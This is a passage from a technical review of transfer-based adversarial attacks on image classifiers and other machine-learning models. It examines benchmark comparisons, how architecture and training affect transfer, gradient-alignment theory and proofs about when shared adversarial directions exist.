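Under the benchmark's common settings, many newer attacks are no better than older ones. Variance tuning averages 52.7% over the thirteen models. Of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after it, ten have a lower average, and three of those are also below plain MI-FGSM. Among the transformation methods, seven of the fifteen listed after the diversity ensemble method, which averages gradients over several resized copies, do worse than it does.

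Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons. Some researchers left out strong baselines, and some tested transformation-based attacks only against gradient-based ones, which are often weaker.

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks in *SoK* and found similar problems. One is that researchers compare attackers who know different amounts. They reran one such comparison, in which an attack that combined queries with four surrogates averaged 1,242 queries per image, while Square Attack, which uses only queries, averaged 2,317. They then gave Square Attack the same four surrogates in the simplest way they could, trying transfer examples first and running Square Attack only on the images where these failed. Its average fell to 117 queries.

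Fixing the number of steps can also distort a comparison. In targeted attacks on DenseNet-201, a convolutional network, MIDI-FGSM succeeded less than 20% of the time after the customary 40 steps, but nearly 80% of the time when it ran for longer. That longer run still took less time than 40 steps of an attack based on Admix. Another attack, SMI-FGSM, did slightly better than MIDI-FGSM after the same number of steps. But attackers care about time, and MIDI-FGSM ran almost twice as fast, so it did better when both attacks ran for the same time.

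Suya and colleagues therefore recommend running attacks until their success rates level off and comparing them using the same amount of computation. The 2026 benchmark instead gives each untargeted attack ten steps, although MEF and OPS compute several gradients per step. They beat MI-FGSM under those rules, but some of their lead may come from the extra computation.

Knowing when to stop is harder in a transfer attack than in a white-box one. In these experiments, success on the surrogate reached 100% almost at once, while success on the target kept rising for much longer, so an attacker who stopped when the surrogate erred would have stopped too early. Waiting for the surrogate's loss to level off doesn't always work either. Against an adversarially trained Inception-v3, success peaked at about the tenth step, though the surrogate's loss kept rising.

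With a large enough perturbation budget, almost every attack fools almost every undefended model, so the attacks' success rates barely differ. Halving the budget from 16/255 to 8/255 can push success below 60%. Against an adversarially trained target, the success rates of the best and worst attacks in the comparison differed by about 30 percentage points.

Pixel rounding and the choice of model weights can also change the results. Many researchers test adversarial images with decimal pixel values, but a real attacker usually has to save an image file, which rounds those values to whole numbers. Wang and colleagues recommend saving the files before testing. They also recommend the newer published weights for ResNet models, which were trained with stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and are harder to fool. Two networks with the same architecture can therefore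 give different transfer rates.

### The same architecture, trained again

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, measured how much such training differences matter. For each pair of models, they perturbed images using one model and tested them on the other, in both directions. They used 5,000 ImageNet images and a PGD attack with 50 steps and a budget of 8/255. They counted only images that both models classified correctly before the attack, so that ordinary errors would not count as successful attacks.

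Their score is the natural logarithm of the percentage of successes, averaged over the two directions. If every attack succeeded in both directions, a pair would score ln 100, or 4.61. The table shows their average scores for pairs with the same architecture, converted back to approximate percentages. ViT-S is a small vision transformer.

| What differs between the two models | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
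|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 69% | 67% |
| Settings such as learning rate | 57% | 68% |
| Training method, such as augmentation or type of supervision | 26% | 31% |

About two thirds of the perturbations still fool a model retrained with only the random start changed. Consistent with this, *TREND* (2020) used ten random starts on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and found that the start mattered little for transfer and the choice of optimiser mattered more.

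Changing the training method reduces transfer far more. Hwang and colleagues compared training methods including self-supervised learning, in which a network first learns from images without labels. Perturbations made on one ResNet-50 fool another trained by a different method only about a quarter of the time. Knowing the target's architecture therefore helps an attacker less than one might expect.

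### Different architectures

Hwang and colleagues ran the same test on every pair from 69 ImageNet models with different architectures. All had an accuracy between 79% and 83%, so that large differences in accuracy would not distort the comparison. The average score was 2.73, a rate of about 15%. This is lower than most of the benchmark's rates, partly because the budget was half as large and the attack was plain PGD, without the improvements that help transfer. The differences between pairs are more informative than the average, and they hardly depended on the attack, since scores from other methods, including MI-FGSM with variance tuning, correlated highly with the PGD scores.

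They conclude that architecture makes models differ more than training does. But they acknowledge that models with different architectures also have different starting weights and settings, and in part different training methods, so the 15% doesn't measure the effect of architecture alone. On their logarithmic scale, a change of training method alone accounts for more than half of the fall from 4.22, the average for a new random start, to 2.73. That share is approximate, because they excluded models with unusual training from the 69. A clean test would train every architecture with every method.

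Hwang and colleagues described each model by 13 architectural components and fitted a statistical model to predict the transfer score between two models from the components they did not share. The basic type, such as convolutional network or transformer, mattered most. The design of the stem, the part of the network that first processes the pixels, mattered about as much as the choice of activation function or the use of attention layers. Efficient variants of convolution made little difference.

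Grouping the models by how well perturbations transfer between them unexpectedly puts some different architectures together. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, falls into the same group as the transformer Swin-T, and both begin by cutting the image into 4 by 4 pixel patches. gMLP-S and ResMLP-S24, which have no attention layers, fall into a group with ViT-S, and all three start from 16 by 16 patches. A larger ViT that uses 32 by 32 patches falls into a different group. It seems plausible that the patch grid shapes the input gradient and so the perturbation, although these designs share other components too.

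Transfer may also depend on network size. Madry, Makelov and colleagues reported in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) that transferred perturbations became less effective as networks gained capacity (roughly, as they got larger).

Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, appear to find the opposite. They transferred 14 attacks among 20 convolutional networks and describe the larger networks as more vulnerable. However, they don't define their success rate, and the numbers look odd. Untargeted PGD has a rate of 46%, while DeepFool, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, has 92%, even though such minimal perturbations usually transfer badly, as Szegedy's group found. If the figures are the accuracy left after the attack, the larger networks were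 more resistant, in line with the 2017 result.

The researchers mainly asked whether networks with similar internal activations fool each other more often. They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment, which compares how two layers group the same set of images. They found no consistent link across networks and attacks. This result doesn't depend on how they defined success, because they looked only at the strength of each correlation, not its sign. The test is still weak, because the similarity scores all lay between 0.32 and 0.57, with a standard deviation of only 0.05, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. A decision tree closely predicted how often attacks transferred for a few types of attack, but the researchers could not find out why, and it failed on most of the others.

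### Different kinds of model

Papernot and colleagues had already shown that perturbations can transfer from logistic regression to decision trees. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) tested classical classifiers, such as support vector machines and decision trees, that receive a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) instead of pixels. The histogram records how strongly the edges in each small cell of the image run in each direction. Its "gradients" are changes in brightness across the image, not input gradients.

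Hsain and colleagues computed FGSM perturbations on a VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 images, with a budget of 4/255, and tested them on other models. Classical classifiers using hand-designed histogram features lost between 16.6% and 59.1% of their original accuracy across eight versions of the histogram. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, lost 14.4%. The researchers conclude that hand-designed features provide no defence.

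That conclusion may be right, but the figures make the transfer look stronger than it is. The researchers tested each classical classifier on its own training images, so its clean accuracy owes a good deal to memorisation. With one version of the histogram, the attack cut the accuracy of a support vector machine with a curved boundary from 74.3% to 31.0%. In cross-validation, which tests a classifier on images held back from training, the same machine scored only 33.4% without any attack, so the attack left it about as accurate as it was on new images. Almost any small change to a memorised image might have had a similar effect.

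The linear support vector machine provides better evidence because it had hardly memorised anything. Its accuracy was 42.0% on its training images and 41.3% in cross-validation, and FGSM reduced it to 27.4%. This fall is hard to interpret fully, though, because the researchers report no test with random noise of the same size, which would also disturb the edges that the histogram records.

FGSM did more damage than PGD in all 32 combinations of classical classifier and histogram. It also did more damage to AlexNet, whose accuracy was about 77% under FGSM and 83% under PGD. Hsain and colleagues present the classical models' results as a reversal of the usual order in neural networks, but AlexNet is a neural network and shows the same order. PGD is stronger on the surrogate. The more likely explanation is that its repeated steps overfit the surrogate, as I-FGSM's do, whatever kind of model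 the target is.

### Different training data

In nearly all these comparisons, the surrogate and the target were trained on the same dataset, and often on the same images. Someone attacking a private model will rarely have a surrogate trained on the same data.

In an early MNIST experiment by Szegedy and colleagues, enlarged perturbations fooled a network trained on the other half of the images far less often than one trained on the same half with different layer sizes. But the experiment compared single networks on an easy task, so we can't infer from it how large the effect would be for modern ImageNet models.

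The gap could be wider when the attacker's data come from a different source. Suya and colleagues sorted the attacks in their survey by how much the attacker's data overlap with the target's. The most studied kind of transfer attack assumes complete overlap. None of the attacks they found used a large dataset with little or no overlap, even though such data are probably the easiest for a real attacker to collect. They cite earlier evidence that success can fall substantially without overlap. Published transfer rates therefore probably overestimate the danger to a model trained on private data.

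Patil, Pathak and colleagues (2026) measured how often adversarial examples transfer between intrusion detectors, which classify network traffic as normal or malicious, when the detectors are trained on the same dataset or on different ones. They trained a random forest and an XGBoost model on each of two public datasets. Both kinds of model combine many decision trees and have no useful gradient, so the researchers used an attack that needs only the model's predicted labels. Between models trained on the same dataset, 89% to 100% of the adversarial examples transferred. Across datasets, only 5% to 44% did, even after the researchers reduced both datasets to the same ten features.

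When the researchers plotted the data, the traffic from the two datasets lay in largely separate regions, which could explain the fall. A detector learns its boundary from the traffic it sees, so a small change that crosses one detector's boundary may be nowhere near the other's. The high rates within a dataset are less informative about model type, since both models are built from trees. The rates of 5% to 44% across datasets may be too high, because a detector makes many mistakes on unfamiliar traffic even without a perturbation. Unless the researchers removed these mistakes first, the rates include some of them.

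## How similar are different models' gradients and decision boundaries?

Whether a perturbation transfers depends on the angle between the two models' input gradients and on how far apart their decision boundaries lie. The angle is easier to measure, and a short calculation gives its effect on the target model's loss when the perturbation is small.

### What alignment does to the loss

Let ĝ be the surrogate's gradient at the clean image and g the target's. With an ℓ2 budget of ε, the attacker's best perturbation on the surrogate is ε·ĝ/‖ĝ‖₂. Demontis and colleagues apply the straight-line approximation to the target's loss and find that this perturbation raises it by

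ε·(ĝ·g)/‖ĝ‖₂ = ε·‖g‖₂·cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with full access to the target could raise its loss by ε·‖g‖₂. The gradient alignment, cos θ, is therefore the fraction of the white-box effect that transfers. The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, so only its direction matters.

In the three-coordinate example from earlier, the surrogate's weights (6, −3, 2) have length 7 and the target's weights (4, 2, 5) have length 6.71. Their dot product is 24 − 6 + 10 = 28, so the formula gives an alignment of 28/(7 × 6.71) = 0.60. A perturbation along the surrogate's gradient lowers the target's margin by 4 per unit of length, which is 60% of the 6.71 a white-box attacker would get.

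For an ℓ∞ budget, the fraction is sign(ĝ)·g/‖g‖₁, which is 7/11 = 0.64 in the example. This can differ greatly from the cosine. If the target's gradient has 100 equal entries, and the surrogate's has the same signs but one entry 100 times as large as the rest, the cosine is only 0.20. The sign perturbations are still identical, so the attack transfers in full. The cosine is the right measure for ℓ2 attacks and a rougher one for FGSM and methods derived from it.

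### Three measures of transferability

Demontis and colleagues turn this analysis into three measures. The first is the size of the target's gradient, which determines how much damage any attacker can do. The second is the alignment between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. The third is the variability of the surrogate's loss, which is the variance of the loss at a given point when the surrogate is trained on different samples of the same data. High variance suggests that the loss has the narrow peaks that make a perturbation overfit the surrogate.

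Gradient size is comparable only between models of the same kind. Multiplying all of a linear classifier's scores by ten makes its margin gradient ten times larger but doesn't move its boundary. Within one kind of model, a larger gradient goes with more errors under attack, as expected. In slides for the paper, Demontis and colleagues give a gradient size of 0.16 for a complex version of a support vector machine with a curved boundary and 0.08 for a simple version. With a budget of 1, a white-box attack made the complex version err on 17% of images and the simple one on 10%.

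### The digit and malware experiments

The first test used MNIST images of 8s and 9s. The researchers trained a complex and a simple version of five kinds of classifier: linear and curved support vector machines, logistic regression, ridge classifiers (linear models fitted by least squares) and small neural networks with two hidden layers. The simple versions had stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights. They trained each surrogate on 5,900 images and each target on a separate 5,900, and repeated the experiment with ten different splits of the data.

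For each pair, they divided the target's error rate under the transferred attack by its error rate under a white-box attack. With a perturbation budget of 1, the correlation between this ratio and gradient alignment was 0.91. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between gradient alignment and the similarity of the two models' perturbations. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the perturbations are computed from the gradients, so similar gradients almost guarantee similar perturbations.

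Simple surrogates did better for every kind of classifier. The table gives the average error rate that each surrogate caused across twelve targets, with a budget of 2.

| Surrogate | Complex version | Simple version |
|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 22% | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 51% |
| Ridge classifier | 21% | 43% |
| Curved support vector machine | 57% | 68% |
| Neural network | 56% | 66% |

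A simple model is a better surrogate for a complex target than an equally complex model of the same kind, because it aligns more closely with the target. Two complex linear support vector machines trained on different images had an alignment of only 0.14, while two simple ones had 0.88. A simple surrogate and a complex target had an alignment of 0.32, more than twice that of the complex pair.

A simple model of the gradients accounts for these numbers. Suppose every gradient is the sum of a part of length 1 that all models share and a part of length n that depends on the training sample, and that these sample-specific parts are orthogonal to the shared part and to each other. The alignment is then

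1/√((1 + n_s²)(1 + n_t²))

where n_s belongs to the surrogate and n_t to the target. The attacker can't reduce n_t, but regularising the surrogate reduces n_s and raises the alignment with every target.

Under this model, the alignment between a complex and a simple version of a classifier should be the geometric mean of the two matched alignments. For linear support vector machines, that is √(0.14 × 0.88) = 0.35, and the measured values were 0.32 and 0.35, depending on which version was the surrogate. The prediction for logistic regression is 0.36, against measured values of 0.35 and 0.37, and for ridge classifiers it is 0.29, against 0.27 and 0.28. The prediction is too high for some pairs of different kinds of classifier. The simple support vector machine and the complex ridge classifier should have an alignment of 0.40 but had 0.26, so the gradients of different learning methods must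 differ by more than chance variation in their training samples would explain.

An attacker using the simple linear support vector machine still caused an average error rate of 64% with only a fifth of the training images, compared with 69% with all of them.

The second test concerned Android malware. The classifiers used 5,000 yes-or-no features of each app, such as the permissions it requests. The attacker could add up to 30 features to a malicious app but not remove any, since removing code might break it. Attacks built on the simpler surrogates again transferred better for all five kinds of classifier, and the differences were statistically significant (p ≤ 0.02).

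Some of the targets in both tests were random forests, which have no useful gradient, so gradient alignment cannot predict how they will respond. Even with a budget of 1, the transferred digit perturbations made the forests err on 43% to 54% of images, which is about the error rate of guessing between two digits. One tree classified a digit as an 8 whenever a certain pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An ℓ2 attack changes almost every pixel slightly, so it is likely to cross some such threshold in every tree. The malware attack changed only a few features, and the forests resisted it much better.

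These experiments are good evidence for the alignment account in small two-class classifiers, but they don't show that it holds for large networks. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) makes a similar complaint about most theories of transfer, and lists gradient similarity among those whose original tests included no defended targets.

### Smoother surrogates on ImageNet

A newer experiment suggests that smoothing also helps large networks, but only up to a point. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) compared versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in the size of the perturbations used in their adversarial training. They used these versions to attack Swin-B, a standard transformer, with MI-FGSM and a perturbation limit of 16/255.

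| Training perturbation (out of 255) | Attack success on Swin-B | Gradient signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 88.4% | 68.6 |
| 1 | 86.0% | 62.6 |
| 2 | 78.4% | 51.6 |
| 4 | 62.2% | 39.6 |
| 8 | 44.4% | 0.4 |

The last column shows how steady the surrogate's gradient is when random noise shifts the pixels by up to 1/255. A ratio of 1 means the steady and random parts of the gradient are equally strong. A tiny amount of adversarial training makes the gradient far steadier and doubles the success rate, much as regularisation did for the digit classifiers.

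Steadiness cannot explain the next part of the table, though. As the training perturbation grows from 0.5 to 4, the ratio falls from 69 to 40, which still leaves about 98% of the gradient's squared length in the steady part, but attack success falls by 26 percentage points. The gradient presumably stays steady but turns away from the gradients of ordinary networks. Jiang and Chen cite earlier work that proposed the same idea, conjecturing that strong adversarial training shifts the data the network learns from and so reduces gradient similarity.

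If so, attacks built on a robust surrogate should work well against a robust target. Djilani and colleagues found that using robust surrogates raised attack success against robust targets by an average of 6.49 percentage points. The gain fits this explanation, though other similarities between robust models could also produce it.

### How many directions work?

The gradient is the direction that raises a model's loss fastest, but other directions raise it too. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) asked how many mutually perpendicular directions an attacker could use instead. Two models are more likely to share some of these directions if each has many.

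A lemma in the paper gives the maximum number of mutually perpendicular unit vectors that can each have a cosine of at least α with the gradient. It is 1/α² rounded down, or the number of input dimensions if that is smaller. The upper limit of 1/α² follows from Pythagoras, because the squared cosines between one vector and a set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. If k directions each have a cosine of at least α, then kα² ≤ 1.

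This limit is attainable. The diagonal (1, 1, …, 1)/√k between k perpendicular axes has a cosine of 1/√k with every axis, and the whole arrangement can be rotated until the diagonal lies along the gradient. With α = 0.2, the limit is 1/0.04 = 25, and the diagonal of 25 axes has a cosine of 1/5 with each.

The value of α comes from the budget and the loss increase that the attacker needs, written γ. A unit vector with cosine α, scaled up to length ε, raises the loss by ε·α·‖g‖₂. Setting this equal to γ gives

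α = γ/(ε·‖g‖₂)

and the number of directions is about (ε·‖g‖₂/γ)². If a full step along the gradient would raise the loss five times as much as necessary, 25 perpendicular directions are also steep enough. Doubling the budget quadruples the number.

The paper prints the reciprocal of this α, apparently by mistake. An attack along the gradient can succeed only if ε·‖g‖₂ is at least γ. The printed α would then be at least 1, which would allow at most one direction. The paper's next sentence makes the same reversal in saying that the number of directions grows with the required loss increase.

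Tramèr and colleagues used this construction on MNIST with an ℓ2 budget of 5. For a pair of fully connected networks, they found an average of 44.28 perpendicular directions that fooled the surrogate, of which 24.87 (56%) also fooled the target. For a pair of convolutional networks, an average of 15.18 directions fooled the surrogate and 2.24 of these (15%) also fooled the target.

The plain gradient step transferred far more often, at 94% and 69%. Much of this difference comes from how the directions are constructed. The k directions average to the gradient direction divided by √k, so their average cosine with the target's gradient is cos θ/√k. With 25 directions and an alignment of 0.5, this average is 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the gradient step. Each direction is only just steep enough to change the surrogate's prediction, so most will fail on a target that responds half as strongly.

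Mixtures of the directions did better. Random perturbations from the space they span fooled the fully connected source model 99% of the time and its target 89% of the time, while the convolutional source and target were fooled 80% and 63% of the time. (The mixtures presumably used positive weights, since reversing a direction should lower the loss.) The adversarial region that two models share is therefore broad. But its measured dimension depends on the budget, and a budget of 5 is large for MNIST. It allows a root-mean-square change of about 0.18 per pixel, nearly twice that of the enlarged perturbations Szegedy's group used.

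### How far apart are the boundaries?

Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between models' decision boundaries directly. They moved in a straight line from a test image and found the point where each of two models changed its prediction. They repeated this in an adversarial direction, towards the nearest test image of another class, and towards a random input. The models were a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network.

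In most cases, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to the first boundary. For logistic regression, the boundary was about 4 units away in the direction of another class, and the other models' boundaries lay within 1 unit of it. This is not very surprising, because two accurate classifiers must both change their prediction somewhere between an image of a 4 and an image of a 9. The small gaps in random directions are more surprising, because there is no training data there to make the models agree.

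In a test with two neural networks, the source's boundary was on average 1.64 units away in the adversarial direction, and the average gap between the two models' boundaries was 0.32. If the target's boundary is the farther one, a typical perturbation must overshoot the source's boundary by 0.32, for a total length of 1.96, to fool both models. One that stops at 1.7 fools only the source. The attack allowed perturbations of length up to 5, more than twice what was needed, though the gap for a particular image can be larger than average.

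When the target was adversarially trained, the gap grew to 0.63 and the required length to 2.27, still far below 5. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the training had hardly moved the boundary and had mainly made the gradient less useful to a white-box attacker, a problem known as gradient masking.

This conclusion doesn't extend to modern defences. Djilani and colleagues tested LGV, a strong transfer attack that builds many surrogates by varying one network's weights. Its success rate fell from 87.39% on an undefended ImageNet model to 2.17% on an adversarially trained one from 2020. The tests used a budget of 4/255, which leaves less room for overshoot, but so large a drop suggests that better training does move the boundary.

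The one exception among the 2017 results is that the gaps in the adversarial direction were much larger when the support vector machine was the source. The researchers suspect this is because their implementation handled the ten classes by training a separate classifier for each digit against all the others.

### The puzzle of nearly orthogonal gradients

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) reported an apparent counterexample to the alignment account in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They compared five ImageNet networks (three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) on 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. The average cosine between two networks' gradients was between 0.01 and 0.04, which the researchers called almost orthogonal. According to the formula, a transferred perturbation should have only 1% to 4% of the white-box effect. Yet a single step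 along VGG-16's gradient made ResNet-50 misclassify 85% of the images, and the rate across all pairs of networks was between 75% and 93%.

The size of the step explains much of this transfer. These perturbations changed the colour values by a root mean square of about 23 on the 0–255 scale, which is more than the 2026 benchmark allows for any single value. The researchers also used an optimiser to make much smaller perturbations, of about 1.2 to 1.6 on that scale. These fooled the surrogate on every image, but the other networks on no more than 16% of them.

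These networks take about 150,000 input values, so a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.0026 with the gradient. A cosine of 0.02 is about eight times that, so a perturbation of size 23 along the surrogate's gradient should move the target's scores about as far as random noise of size 180. Liu and colleagues found that much smaller random noise caused errors: the five networks misclassified 14% to 33% of images with noise of size 24, and 33% to 64% with noise of size 37. If the straight-line approximation held over such distances, these tiny cosines would be more than enough for transfer.

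Even the small differences between the cosines seem to be related to how well attacks transfer. GoogLeNet's gradients were the least aligned with those of the ResNets, with a cosine of 0.01, and its perturbations had the lowest success rate, or tied for it, on each of the three ResNets. With 100 images, a difference of a few percentage points could be chance, but the pattern matches the formula's prediction.

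So the low cosines don't refute the account, but another of Liu and colleagues' observations is harder to fit into it. They moved a photograph of an anemone fish forwards and backwards along VGG-16's gradient. Moving backwards should make the network more confident in the correct class. Instead, the networks began to misclassify the image after a much shorter distance in this direction than in a random one. The researchers attribute this to the gradient changing direction as the image moves.

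The networks may therefore be sensitive along the same directions, whether the image moves forward or backward along them. An average cosine could miss this, because it would be zero if two networks' gradients lay along the same line but pointed the same way on half the images and opposite ways on the rest. Liu and colleagues report only averages, and they drew these maps for a single photograph, so the shared sensitivity remains a guess.

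*FlyHack* (2026) reports a small result of the same kind, comparing models of a fly's visual system, built on the wiring of its neurons, with convolutional networks that do the same motion task. Convolutional networks of the same size but with different random starts had an average gradient cosine of −0.08. The formula would predict that a perturbation made for one network helps the other network, but half of the perturbations transferred at a fixed budget. The fly models had an average cosine of 0.14 and a transfer rate of 61%. The convolutional networks' transfer rate is based on only 24 outcomes, and *FlyHack* treats it as descriptive.

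Liu and colleagues' maps also help explain why targeted attacks transfer so badly. The edges of the correct class's region lined up well across the five networks, which is all an untargeted attack needs, but the classes beyond those edges differed. When a step along VGG-16's gradient fooled both VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the two networks gave the same wrong class only 21% of the time. Each map contained at most 21 of the 1,000 classes, so for nearly every target class, no point on the map would produce a successful attack.

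### What the gradient at the clean image misses

Most measurements of alignment use the gradient at the unperturbed image. That gradient may describe only the image's immediate surroundings, which an attack with many steps soon leaves. In Liu and colleagues' map for VGG-16, the region of correct predictions contained a small hole of wrong ones. The other networks had no such hole, so an attack that ends there fools VGG-16 but may not fool them.

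Tramèr and colleagues saw a related failure with an attack that stays within the region around the image where the network is exactly linear. It fooled the source on 93% of images, but its perturbations transferred only 17% of the time, compared with 95% for a plain gradient step. The source's gradient describes the source exactly within that region, so the perturbations must fail to transfer because the target's boundary lies elsewhere or farther out.

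Jiang and Chen measured how quickly the gradient changes near an image. They shifted the pixels randomly by up to 1/255 and computed the cosine between the old and new gradients of the same network. The cosine was 0.64 for ResNet-50, 0.84 for VGG-16, 0.90 for a vision transformer and 0.36 for Swin-B. For most adversarially trained networks, it was about 0.98 or higher.

When a network's gradient changes direction over tiny distances, it agrees less with other networks' gradients, but this effect is too weak to explain the low cosines that Liu and colleagues report. If these changes are independent between networks, they should multiply the alignment of ResNet-50 and VGG-16 by about √(0.64 × 0.84) = 0.73. That would reduce an alignment of 0.03 to 0.02, but one of 0.5 only to about 0.37. Most of the disagreement must therefore come from differences that persist over larger distances.

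The same researchers then tested whether alignment matters along the attack's path. They ran ten-step attacks on eight pairs of surrogate and target, with and without random resizing of the image, and looked at the images where resizing changed the outcome. They measured alignment between the signs of the gradients, which suits a sign-based attack. In all eight pairs, the outcome was related to the change in average alignment over the ten steps, with a median correlation of 0.22, but not to the change in alignment at the clean image.

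This result supports the alignment account, but alignment explains little about individual images, since a correlation of 0.22 corresponds to about 5% of the variation. The target's margin, summed over the steps, had a correlation of 0.34, but the margin is nearly the same thing as the outcome. The experiment examined the effect of resizing, so the base attack's success could depend more strongly on alignment.

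*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also objects that the cosine similarity between gradients treats every pixel as active, even though classifiers trained for robustness have gradients close to zero at many pixels and effectively ignore them. This hardly matters for an ℓ2 attack, because entries near zero add almost nothing to the cosine. It matters more for sign-based attacks and measures of sign agreement, where a pixel with a negligible gradient counts as much as any other.

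### Changing the alignment on purpose

All of this evidence is correlational, and models with similar gradients tend to be similar in other ways. Two groups therefore tried to change gradient alignment directly. *Reducing Adversarial Example* (2019) adds a penalty on the cosine between two models' gradients during training, to show that alignment alone is a significant cause of transfer. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) trains a model to have gradients orthogonal to a reference model's, and reports better resistance to transferred attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

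Such interventions are better evidence than a correlation, but they are hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' networks, which had nearly orthogonal gradients without any special training and still shared most of their mistakes. The penalty may change more than the gradient at the training images and push the boundaries themselves apart. It may instead remove the last few hundredths of alignment, which are enough for transfer when there are 150,000 input values. It could also mask the gradient without moving the boundary, although *Reducing Adversarial Example* says its method does not do this. Measuring the distance between the two models' boundaries before and after the training, as Tramèr and colleagues did for adversarial training, would help distinguish these possibilities.

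## When can transfer be proved, and when does it fail?

Most theorems about transfer prove only that some perturbation fools both the surrogate and the target model. An attacker who follows the surrogate's gradient may compute a different perturbation, so the attack can fail even when a shared one exists.

### Linear classifiers on the same data

Suppose the training examples belong to two classes, positive and negative, and some linear classifier gets all of them right. Usually many linear classifiers do. Let w* be the weight vector of the max-margin classifier, the one whose boundary is farthest from the nearest example. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, 2018) proved that moving a positive example far enough against w*, or a negative one far enough along it, changes the prediction of every linear classifier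 that separates the training examples.

The proof is short. By standard theory, w* is a weighted sum of the training examples, w* = Σαᵢyᵢxᵢ, where no αᵢ is negative and Σαᵢyᵢ = 0. Take any other separating classifier, with weights w and constant b. It gets every example right, so yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) > 0, which means that yᵢ(w·xᵢ) > −yᵢb. Multiplying by αᵢ and adding up gives

w·w* = Σαᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ) > −bΣαᵢyᵢ = 0

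A step against w* therefore lowers the other classifier's score at a constant rate, and a long enough step makes the score negative.

The step may have to be too long to count as a small perturbation, though, because the theorem sets no limit on its length. Charles and colleagues use three examples, with positives at (−1, 1) and (1, 1) and a negative at (0, −1). Here w* is (0, 1) and γ* is 1. The classifier with score 1.5x₁ + x₂ + 0.75 separates the examples and gives (1, 1) a score of 3.25. An attacker who moves this example straight down must go more than 3.25 units to change the prediction, but the negative example is only 2.24 units away.

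Charles and colleagues also show how long the step must be. If an example lies at distance D from a classifier's boundary, and the nearest example lies at distance γ, any step longer than γ*D/γ is enough to cross it. They also state that one fixed length works for every example and every separating classifier, which is false. With positives at (0, 1) and (10, 1) and a negative at (0, −1), a classifier with weights (1, 0.001) and no constant separates all three, but the example at (10, 1) must move down more than 10,000 units to cross the boundary.

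An attacker with a linear surrogate would follow the surrogate's own weights rather than w*, and Charles and colleagues illustrate how this can fail. In the three-example dataset, suppose the surrogate has weights (1.5, 1) and the target has weights (−1.5, 1), both with the constant 0.75. Both classify all three examples correctly. Moving a positive example by −(1.5, 1) lowers the surrogate's score by 3.25 but raises the target's by 1.25, so a longer step only makes the target more confident in the correct class. The gradient alignment is −0.38. Moving the example straight down would lower both scores, but an attacker following the surrogate's gradient moves it in a different direction.

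The length bound also shows when the gradient will transfer. It implies that the cosine between w and w* is at least γ/γ*. If both classifiers reach a fraction r of the maximum margin, each weight vector lies within an angle of arccos r of w*, and their alignment with each other is at least 2r² − 1. This is positive once r exceeds 0.71, and it is 0.62 when r is 0.9. In the example where transfer fails, r is 0.14. Linear classifiers with margins close to the maximum must therefore have similar gradients. This may partly explain why stronger regularisation raised alignment in the experiments by Demontis and colleagues.

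### Separate training sets and more classes

Two models rarely train on exactly the same examples. Charles and colleagues therefore consider two linear classifiers trained independently on separate samples of n examples from the same distribution. Each classifier must get at least a fraction 1 − ρ of its own sample right with a score of at least 1 for the correct class. No input may be longer than R, and no weight vector longer than B. With probability at least 1 − 4/n², there is then one direction that is adversarial for both classifiers on at least

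(1 − 2ρ)n − 2BR√n − 4√(n ln n)

examples from each sample.

The proof reduces this case to the earlier one. A classifier that is confidently right on its own sample will probably be right on most of the other sample too. The proof then uses only the examples that both classifiers get right. Both classifiers separate this smaller set, so its max-margin direction fools both.

The guarantee is weak at ordinary sample sizes. With n = 10,000 and ρ = 0.05, the formula gives about 7,786 − 200BR examples, which is negative once BR exceeds 39. The attacker also can't compute this direction from the surrogate alone, because it depends on which examples the target gets right.

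With more than two classes, the difference between a linear model's weight vectors for classes k and l acts as a two-class linear classifier. Some shared direction therefore makes every accurate linear model prefer l to k. The models may still choose a third class, so the result covers untargeted attacks but not targeted ones.

### ReLU networks with nonnegative output weights

A two-layer ReLU network has one layer of hidden units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant and replaces a negative result with zero. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units' values. Charles and colleagues study networks whose output weights are all zero or positive, and which predict the positive class when the output exceeds a threshold. They prove that any vector from a negative training example to a positive one is an adversarial direction for every such network that classifies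 the training set correctly. This holds at every input that the network correctly labels negative.

Their proof uses the convexity of the region that the network labels negative, but there is a more direct argument. The output is higher at the positive example than at the negative one, so at least one unit with a positive output weight must rise along v. Moving along v from any other starting point eventually switches that unit on, and its activation then grows without limit. The other units can't cancel this growth because none has a negative output weight.

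This assumption excludes most ordinary networks, which have output weights of both signs. The result also covers only one class. For example, a network with the output max(x₁ − 0.5, 0) + max(−x₁ − 0.5, 0) and a threshold of zero labels a vertical strip as negative and everything on either side as positive. It classifies the three examples correctly. Moving left can fool it at (1, 1) and moving right can fool it at (−1, 1), but no single direction works at both points.

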